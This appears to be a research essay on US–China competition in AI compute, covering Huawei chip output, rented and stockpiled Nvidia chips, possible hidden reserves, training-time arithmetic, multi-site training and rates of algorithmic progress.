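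Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028 would raise its output to about 11% of Nvidia's, but Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Spare dies could still cause a surprise. If factories make logic dies faster than memory makers can supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), unused dies will pile up. Huawei could then turn them into finished chips without waiting for new dies if it found a new source of HBM. Estimates of chip output based on memory supply would leave out these chips if the HBM came from an unknown supplier.

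### Rented chips

American export controls mainly restrict where chips can go, but a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia or Virginia and use them over the internet. Epoch AI notes that this is generally legal if the customer is not on a sanctions list and does not use the chips for a prohibited purpose. In testimony published as *AI and the American Dream* (2026), David Feith of the Hudson Institute told a Senate committee that the Biden administration restricted remote access in its final days. The Trump administration undid the restriction and had not replaced it when he testified in June 2026.

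Since 2025, Chinese companies had also apparently been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries abroad, using a gap in the American rules. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department said such sales need a licence. Feith wants Congress to find out how many chips had already been shipped. The guidance he describes concerns sales, so renting chips is a separate question.

Nobody publishes a total for the chips Chinese firms rent, because the companies that know it have little reason to disclose it. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. A rule proposed in January 2024 would require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but the government has not put it into effect. ChinaTalk therefore estimated the total by adding up known projects and allowing for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty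 in the estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between China and the data centres. A commenter on its article disagreed, probably rightly. During training, chips exchange data mostly with one another, so the distance to China hardly matters if the whole run takes place at one site. The commenter thought Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

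Rented chips are a poor secret reserve, since the cloud provider knows how many machines the customer has and how much power they use. They are also easy to lose. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would bring cloud access under export-control law. If Washington cut off all such access, ChinaTalk's total would fall by more than a third. A Chinese laboratory that expected this would have reason to do its largest training runs abroad soon.

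### The H200s that stopped in Hong Kong

The largest known reserve of idle chips is in Hong Kong. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting there for permission to enter mainland China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and more memory, so the stock equals about 600,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power inside China.

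Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, had expected such chips to be China's main source of new compute in 2026. He forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. At about 2.5 H100e per B300, his forecast compares with later reports as follows:

| Source | Forecast for 2026 (H100e) | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
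| Legal H200s | 480,000 | Tens of thousands reached the mainland by early November |
| Huawei chips | 200,000 | 880,000 expected for the year (Epoch AI) |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 120,000 | No comparable estimate |
| Total | 800,000 | Probably within his interval |

Most of the imports did not arrive. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" to China. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By November, several large internet companies had received about that many.

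Beijing was the main obstacle by then. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But an American export licence does not permit a company to import the chips into China. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the Emerging Technology Observatory finds that many Chinese commentators fear depending on a supply that Washington could cut off. Chinese officials reportedly planned to let companies import fewer than 200,000 H200s for training, and to have the companies run their models on Chinese chips where possible.

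Grunewald seems to have underestimated Huawei by even more than he overestimated imports. He expected the shortage of HBM to limit Huawei's production, but half the chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026 use other memory. Grunewald and Epoch AI also convert chips differently, which may explain part of the gap between their estimates. TrendForce, in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), also expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market this year.

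The stock in Hong Kong supports the view that a lead can change quickly. Kessler testified in July that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. If both Kessler and Reuters' sources were right, 600,000 chips arrived in less than four months, and the size of the stock became public only in November.

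Beijing could let the chips in with a single decision, but companies would still need somewhere to run them. At about 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 420 megawatts. Companies must keep most of their licensed H200s in Hong Kong, but the city cannot power the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

A much larger flow of chips to China could shrink the American lead in computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted H200 exports would reduce that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and how the chips are used. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s, five times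 the Hong Kong stock, would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

Idle chips also quickly become a smaller share of the world's AI computing power. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. The 600,000 H200s would have been 3% of the world's total at the end of 2025, but will be only about 1.4% once Nvidia's 2026 output is added.

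### What Beijing can see of American computing power

Beijing can learn a great deal about American chips from company accounts. In November 2026, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for a single quarter. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) also lists details from the filing, including the first customers for Nvidia's newest systems, its sales to the largest cloud companies and its $390 billion in supply commitments. There is no equivalent source for Huawei. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters, because too little information is available.

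But the American total is so large that small errors in it matter. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of Google's own chips at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. That interval is 1.4 million H100e wide, which is more than all the computing power Epoch AI counts as Chinese-owned. Outsiders can also learn little from company accounts about how much of a fleet is serving customers and how much is doing research. If Google moved a tenth of its roughly 5 million H100e to one project, that project would gain more computing power than China has from all its legal imports.

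Neither government publishes a count of the AI chips its military and intelligence services use. Most of these chips are probably already in the national totals, because a chip sold to an army still appears in the maker's sales, but outsiders cannot see which chips the army has. A secret programme could add to the total only if its chips came from an unknown supplier or from a maker that analysts leave out. ChinaTalk, for example, omits Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000 chips but publish too little data to be counted.

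China's public computing centres add to the uncertainty. In 2023, the country had 14 national supercomputing centres and 60 "intelligent computing" centres, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). The government set a national target of 300 exaflops for 2025, measured in 32-bit operations, but this figure can't be reliably converted into a number of AI chips. A state that already controls such centres could reassign their chips without buying more.

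### Where a large reserve could sit

Hidden chips would be easiest to find at a newly built site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes an AI data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100e, not far below the secret 100,000-chip site discussed earlier. Satellite images show workers clearing the land in October 2023 and the first building in operation by June 2025. Analysts treat blurred cooling fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside as signs that a building is running. They estimate its power from the cooling equipment, and a local government notice helped them date the completion of another building.

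Such images cannot show which chips are inside. Epoch AI assumes that Horinger's 170 megawatts supply Ascend chips. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, an H100 does about a quarter more computation per watt than an Ascend 910C, and a Blackwell B200 does about twice as much as the Ascend. A similar building full of smuggled Blackwell chips could therefore have about twice the computing power estimated from its cooling equipment. For the same reason, a government that wanted a small, inconspicuous site would do better to fill it with Blackwell chips and keep its Ascends at known sites.

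Dividing the chips among existing data centres would leave no construction to photograph. By Hanso's count, China had 633 large data centres in 2023. Spreading 100,000 H100s across 50 of them would add 2,000 chips to each. Those chips would draw 1.4 megawatts per site, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. That might look like ordinary growth, though the chips would be harder to use together.

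A reserve of parts or boxed chips would use hardly any electricity, so it would be easier to detect through purchases than through power use. Epoch AI estimates HBM smuggling partly from sudden jumps in the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung products, though it calls the result highly speculative. Even small orders can become public. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the American blacklist, published a procurement result for just two H200 cards, though a military buyer would presumably not publish its purchases.

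By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Such high prices suggest that private companies don't have large stocks to sell to one another. They don't rule out a government reserve, which would raise prices by keeping chips off the market.

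## How fast spare chips can become a stronger model

A reserve of chips changes the lead only once somebody has used it to get better AI. On paper, that could take less than a week. The length of a training run is

T = C / (N × s × u)

Here C is the number of operations in the run, N is the number of chips, s is each chip's peak speed and u is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. According to Blablová and Rahman, an H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion operations a second, or about 10^15. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second and finish a run of 10^26 operations in 5 × 10^6 seconds, or 58 days. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 needed fewer than 10^26 operations. The 660,000 H100e that smugglers may have brought into China by the end of 2025 would finish the same run in 4.4 days if they all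 worked together in one place.

The four-day figure assumes that 13 times as many chips work 13 times as fast. But training happens in steps, and each step must finish before the next can begin. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, combine their results and adjust the model's parameters. If 50,000 chips take ten seconds for each of 500,000 steps, 660,000 chips would have to finish each step in about three-quarters of a second to meet the four-day figure. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that adding chips to a run also means moving more data every second, both inside each chip and between chips. Developers can use bigger batches and fewer steps, but beyond a certain size, the model learns little more from a bigger batch.

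An owner of 660,000 chips would therefore get more from a larger run than from a very short one. In 58 days, the chips could perform 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips for around two months, or roughly 3 × 10^25 operations at the same utilisation.

The work before and after the main run would take just as long. Suppose a team spends 90 days preparing data and testing small models, 58 days on the main run, and 60 days on reinforcement learning and final tests. Cutting the main run to 4.4 days would shorten the project by only about a quarter, from 208 days to 154.

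### Why scattered chips are not a cluster

Training a frontier model usually requires identical chips in near-perfect synchronisation (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Smuggled chips come in several generations and belong to many owners. If a run divides the work equally between 1,000 H100s and 1,000 chips that are 2.5 times as fast, the faster chips spend most of their time waiting. The 2,000 chips then do the work of 2,000 H100s instead of 3,500. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but they have to adapt the software to each mixture of chips.

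Faults become more frequent as a cluster grows. If a chip or its connections fail once every five years on average, 50,000 chips have about 27 failures a day, and 660,000 have one every four minutes. Operators must save a run's progress often and replace failed machines quickly, so they have to keep some chips on standby. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) counts these spares as idle compute, along with machines under repair and new racks that have not started work. Some of a company's "idle" chips are therefore unavailable for a larger run.

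The chips would also need a great deal of electricity. At 700 watts each, 660,000 H100s would draw 462 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Huawei's whole Horinger site has 170 megawatts and took about 20 months to go from cleared land to its first working building. A government could avoid construction by using existing data centres, but it would then have to make distant sites work together, take chips from companies already using them, and persuade those companies' engineers to work on one project.

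### Training over several sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed training" to mean a run that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, as opposed to one in which several parties contribute the hardware. A government project would be distributed in this sense, and could install the connections it needed.

In data parallelism, the usual method, each site keeps a full copy of the model, trains it on different data and exchanges its proposed changes with the other sites after every batch. The changes are as large as the model. For a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V3, they take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Over a home internet connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take two days. Epoch AI estimates that training a model like V3 this way would take 5,000 years.

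A dedicated fibre link carrying a terabit a second would cut each exchange to about 11 seconds, but that would still more than double a ten-second step if the chips waited for it. The DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication") methods reduce the delay by letting each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. With one exchange every 100 steps, the 11 seconds would add only about 1% to the training time. A slower link of 100 gigabits a second would add about 11%. However, the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the final model may be somewhat worse for the same amount of compute.

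SemiAnalysis reports that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across multiple data centres, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all planning larger multi-site runs. In April 2026, Google DeepMind presented Decoupled DiLoCo, a distributed training method that Douillard describes as needing less bandwidth and coping better with hardware failures. Limited bandwidth and hardware failures are two of the main obstacles for a state trying to train a model on scattered chips. Start-ups including Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models with billions of parameters over the internet, but these are far smaller than frontier models.

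Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites, connected by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network, would be technically feasible. This is good evidence that distance alone does not prevent a large run, but weaker evidence that such a run could be hidden, because companies would have to build new data centres averaging more than 400 megawatts each next to existing gas power plants.

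Spreading 100,000 chips over 50 existing data centres, as in the earlier example, would put 2,000 at each, enough to hold a copy of a large model. Training a model of V3's size with common methods takes about 10 terabytes of memory, as much as 135 H100s have. A single smuggled server with eight chips has far too little. Scattered chips are therefore most useful for training if their owner can gather them into groups of at least several hundred and connect the groups with fast links. China's state-owned telecoms companies could provide the links without a foreign supplier, but someone would still have to move and install the servers.

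### Large runs on Huawei chips

In theory, Huawei's chips are fast enough to train a leading model. The Horinger site, with an estimated 81,000 H100e, could complete 10^26 operations in about 48 days at 30% utilisation if it worked as one cluster. Blablová and Rahman calculated in July 2025 that all Ascend chips together could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year, enough for a hundred runs of that size. But they thought the chips were probably insufficient to train leading models, because dozens of developers shared them, many were used to serve customers, and large Huawei clusters had a history of poor utilisation.

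Huawei had tried to fix the slow links between its chips with a custom network that connects 384 of them, but the network had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's equivalent. Developers also complained that Huawei's software crashed frequently. The software dates from 2019, twelve years after Nvidia's, and Huawei was sending engineers to help customers move their training programs to it.

The completed runs were modest. In January 2024, the Chinese company iFLYTEK released what was reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and it released a reasoning model a year later. Every run that Huawei had disclosed by July 2025 used only several thousand chips. At 30% utilisation, 5,000 Ascend 910Cs would need about 2.8 years to perform 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascends suggests that even a strong team with Huawei's help could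 lose months trying to train on them. But these are engineering problems, and Huawei has since had more time and many more chips to work on them. A successful run on 50,000 Ascends would be better evidence that China could use a domestic reserve for training than another rise in Huawei's output would be.

### Taking chips from customers

A company that already runs large clusters can avoid most of these delays by moving chips from serving customers to research. The machines already have power and working software, and the staff know how to use them. Anthropic schedules training around its customers' busiest hours to save money, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). If that is right, the company already switches some of its chips between serving customers and training within a day.

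In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on its compute use with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One reason it gave is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 12% of the company's research compute went to AI-driven research and about 6% to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

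Those percentages divide up research compute, so they do not show how much research would gain if compute were switched from serving customers. Anthropic's stock-market filing is more useful here. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI puts research compute at $4.1 billion and compute for serving customers at about $2.7 billion. Larsen and Dean's invented example of a company's compute use is close to what a research-heavy laboratory might report.

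| | Research | Customers | Research compute added by a full switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 66% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, if the rest was all research | Over $5.9 billion | Under $3 billion | Under 50% |
| Larsen and Dean's example | 64% of compute | 19% of compute | 30% |

The Anthropic figures measure spending, and a dollar may buy more computation on one contract than on another. Still, they show that Anthropic could not multiply its research compute several times over by no longer serving customers, because research already uses most of its chips. A company with many more users per researcher would have more to gain.

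The extra compute would speed up research by a smaller percentage than compute itself grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same researchers and 50% more compute, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast (1.5^0.45), so a year's progress would take about ten months.

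The gain could be larger if the company used the chips to run AI researchers. AI-driven research already used 12% of Anthropic's total research compute. Adding chips equal to half of that total would give AI-driven research about five times as much compute. If AI systems did all the research labour, having five times as many would make progress roughly 2.5 times as fast in the same model. This is an upper limit because people still do some of the work and extra AI researchers need experiments to run.

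A full switch would also be expensive. In 2025, Anthropic would have given up $4.5 billion of revenue to gain $2.7 billion worth of compute. Its customers could also leave quickly. Axios reports that when Anthropic limited use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits. A company might accept such losses for a few weeks if it thought a decisive result was close, or for longer if a government paid. Outsiders would not know how the company was using its chips unless independent auditors checked its records, as *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes.

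Laboratories can also redirect the compute they use for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. If the same proportions held today, stopping the experiments could more than double the compute for a final run, though the company would learn less about how to build the next model.

There are also many chips outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. That would leave more than 10 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100e outside those laboratories. Some of this capacity can be rented. SpaceX already rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, its rivals in AI. If the American government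 wanted one very large project, it could help a laboratory rent working clusters instead of waiting for new ones. China could do the same, but on a much smaller scale.

### More copies and longer thinking

Spare chips can also improve results without any new training. A laboratory can let its model work on a problem for longer, or run many copies and choose the best answer. If one attempt has a 2% chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 18% chance of at least one success and a hundred have an 87% chance, because

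P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance for each attempt and n is the number of attempts. The method works best when a computer can check the answers, as it can with a mathematical proof or an attempt to break into a test network. It works poorly when nobody can tell which of the hundred answers is right, or when every copy makes the same mistake. If a problem is entirely beyond the model, p is zero and more attempts don't help.

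Running copies of a model is the easiest use for scattered chips, because copies working on separate problems don't need to communicate. A server with eight H200s has enough memory to run a 671-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Huawei's chips are also better suited to running models than to large training runs. Blablová and Rahman note that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

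Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. That is about eight per H100e, if its fleet was still the 2 to 3 million H100e it used at the end of 2025. At that rate, a hidden site with 100,000 H100e could run the equivalent of roughly 800,000 researchers, again with an error of perhaps a factor of ten. These would all be copies of whatever model the owner already had. A follower's copies of a weaker model might find many more ordinary software flaws but still miss an attack that only a stronger model could devise.

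Running many copies of a model can also gradually improve it. In reinforcement learning, the copies attempt large numbers of problems, and the laboratory trains the model on the attempts that succeed. Scattered sites can generate these attempts and send them to a central cluster as text, which takes far less bandwidth than exchanging parameters after every batch. The sites need a fresh copy of the model from time to time, but they don't have to stay synchronized. A state with one good cluster and many isolated servers could therefore use all of them in the same project.

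### From days to years

These routes take very different amounts of time. The estimates below are rough and assume a competent team with a good existing model:

| Use of spare chips | Time to a noticeable gain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| More copies or longer thinking on working servers | Hours to days | Quality of the existing model |
| Moving chips from customers to research | Days to move them, months for a better model | Experiments and lost revenue |
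| Training on a large cluster that already works | About three to seven months | Preparation, the run itself and later training |
| Linking several large sites that already work | Six months to a year | Network, software and mixed chips |
| Building a new site for stored chips | Two years or more | Construction and electricity |

The leader has an advantage in the fastest two because it has more working chips and a better model. A follower with a hidden reserve would mostly depend on the slower ones, unless its chips were already in servers. China's best opportunity for a quick gain may be the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. If Beijing let the chips in and companies had enough spare power, those companies could run existing Chinese models on them as soon as workers had installed the servers, months before anyone could finish training a new model on them.

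## How large algorithmic advances are and who can use them

The value of a stock of chips also depends on how well its owner can use it. Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of AI is falling range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose a leading laboratory trains a model on 50,000 H100s for 58 days, as in the earlier example. A rival that started a year later and took equally long would need far fewer chips to match it:

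| Yearly gain in efficiency | H100s needed a year later |
|---|---|
| 3× | 17,000 |
| 6× | 8,300 |
| 16× | 3,100 |
| 60× | 830 |

At the lowest rate, the chips alone would draw about 12 megawatts. At the highest, they would draw 0.6 megawatts and fit into about a hundred servers. A follower's chance of catching up undetected therefore depends heavily on which rate applies. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

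### What the rates measure

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covers language model pretraining from 2012 to 2023. It assumes that methods improved at a constant rate and that all labs had equally good methods at any time. Ho now calls the second assumption clearly false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he accepts that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower, or substantially faster.

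For the later figure of sixfold, Ho and colleagues used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a method and differ in compute. On average, k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, each year. But the estimate of k uses only twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of about 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

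*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the AI safety research institute MIRI, reports the highest rates. For each level of capability, it identifies the first model to reach that level and later models that reached it with less compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and almost 60-fold a year in a weighted average. In one case, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 used about a tenth of the training compute of a Qwen2.5 version from seven and a half months earlier and outscored it.

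A critic objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their makers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. When the author repeated the calculation without those two models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. The method is still fragile, since the rates for individual levels range from about 2 to 30,000. The author's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

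Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because later developers know that the level is reachable, often know roughly how the first laboratory reached it, and can train on the outputs of stronger models. These advantages don't take them past the leader. The 16- to 60-fold rates are therefore a guide to how quickly a strong model's abilities spread to owners of small clusters. The lower rates are more relevant to a rival trying to overtake the leader, though they leave out much of the progress made after pretraining. Ho's best guess for all of training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

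### Two changes behind most of the gain

From 2012 to 2023, the threefold rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigates where this gain came from. Its experiments replaced the modern components of a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, one at a time with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers displaced, but the full set of changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

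That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a better one. The researchers extended these curves to a typical compute budget for 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 operations:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
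|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| A better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | 3,360× | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each change's share is calculated from the logarithm of its gain, so a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. The first two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed total. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

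Both of these gains grow with scale. Compared with an LSTM, a modern Transformer appears to become about 63% more efficient each year, even if nobody improves the design, because developers train with about four times as much compute each year. The yearly gain is zero when the baseline is an older Transformer. These figures imply that the advantage over an LSTM grows roughly as training compute to the power of 0.35, so a developer with ten times the compute gets an advantage about 2.2 times as large.

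A tenfold difference in compute is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If someone discovered another change like the Transformer and everyone adopted it, a tenfold lead in compute would become a 22-fold lead in effective compute, measured against the old design. The follower would still get almost half the leader's improvement, while a start-up with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute would get about a twenty-fourth. Gains that grow with scale therefore handicap small companies much more than a rival state with large clusters.

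Scale also affects who discovers an advance. An innovation that works well at large scale may look only modestly useful, or even harmful, in a small experiment, so a laboratory with few chips could test it and discard it.

These results are extrapolated from much smaller training runs. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, about a hundred thousandth of the 2023 budget. The two changes still accounted for most of the total when the researchers varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% either way, but nobody has tested the extrapolation by training an LSTM at the scale of a modern frontier model. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

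### Gains from better data

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that measures the effects of training data and model design separately. The researchers took a publicly known model design and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 operations. Better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years.

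This is well below threefold a year, partly because the runs were too small to show scale-dependent gains. Gains from better data may instead be larger for smaller models, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can learn almost anything useful. Careful data selection may therefore help the side with fewer chips more. Data also helps explain recent progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, so larger runs of an old design cannot explain the improvement.

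Anyone can use the public collections, but not the leading laboratories' best data. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data that a rival cannot get by reading a paper, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

Single advances are usually small. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds improvements that multiply efficiency by about 1.2, sometimes by about 2, and once in a while by about 10. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which quotes him, suggests that some of these may be double-counted. For example, a company's utilisation may fall from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips. Engineers who then restore it to 60% have improved efficiency by a factor of 1.5, but have only made the new chips work as well as the old ones did. The post tentatively estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the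 corrected balance of model size and training data, better learning algorithms have reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018.

If Amodei is right about the rare tenfold improvements, a rival that kept one secret could overturn a fivefold lead in compute. A secret 1.2-fold improvement would hardly matter, since a rival would need about nine of them to close the same gap.

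### The rule that was wrong for two years

The history of language models includes one clear algorithmic overhang. Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute must therefore choose between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that favoured larger models. A laboratory that followed it with 100 times more compute would train a model about 30 times larger on only three or four times as much data.

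Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the rule in 2022. They found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with a hundred times more compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times as much data. Later researchers traced the original error to experiments on small models, a parameter count that left some out, and a warm-up period that was the same length for every training run.

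Two DeepMind models used a similar amount of compute but divided it differently between model size and training data. Gopher, from December 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, from March 2022, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Epoch AI puts Chinchilla at 111 and Gopher at 104 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, though the error ranges overlap.

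For two years, any laboratory that followed the old rule could have trained a better model on the chips it already had by switching to the better one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates the gain in compute efficiency at 3.7-fold at 2023 scale and below tenfold for most modern runs. These estimates assume that developers followed each rule, which is unclear for many models. A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute would have nearly matched the leader if it alone had known the better rule.

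The mistake probably survived because it did little harm while training runs were small and was hard to find. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that finding it required a series of very large training runs, and that DeepMind found it fairly soon after it began to matter. The laboratories best placed to discover such an overhang are therefore those with the most compute. DeepMind then published the correction, so its rivals could use it too. If it had kept the correction secret, its advantage would have grown with every increase in scale, but so would the benefit to anyone else who checked the old rule.

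### Whether reasoning models were a jump

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and learn to do so largely through reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though each answer takes more compute to produce.

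Progress on benchmarks sped up at around the same time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Progress on a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sped up by 40% that October. The measure tracks how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models can complete.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested these two measures and two others for acceleration. Separate trends for ordinary and reasoning models best described Epoch's general index, METR's measure and an index of mathematics, with the reasoning trend starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. The fourth index, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions,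 which may explain the difference, but the index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may have been much weaker in work that is hard to grade. The date of the break is also uncertain. The estimated date, April 2024, is five months before o1-preview's release, so either something else had already sped up progress or the method cannot date a change that precisely. Ho and colleagues found the same break, but their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none.

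Still, the measures agree, which makes a real jump likely, at least in mathematics and code. The jump did not give OpenAI a long lead. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. R1 scores 139 on Epoch AI's index, above o1-preview at 135 and just below the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024, at 142.

### How an advance reaches a rival

Publication spreads an advance most widely, and rivals with spare chips benefit most, though they still need months to train a model with the new method. Researchers who change jobs bring details that never appear in papers, such as which promising ideas failed. Competitors can learn that an approach works even from a product announcement, which saves them from using compute on the alternatives.

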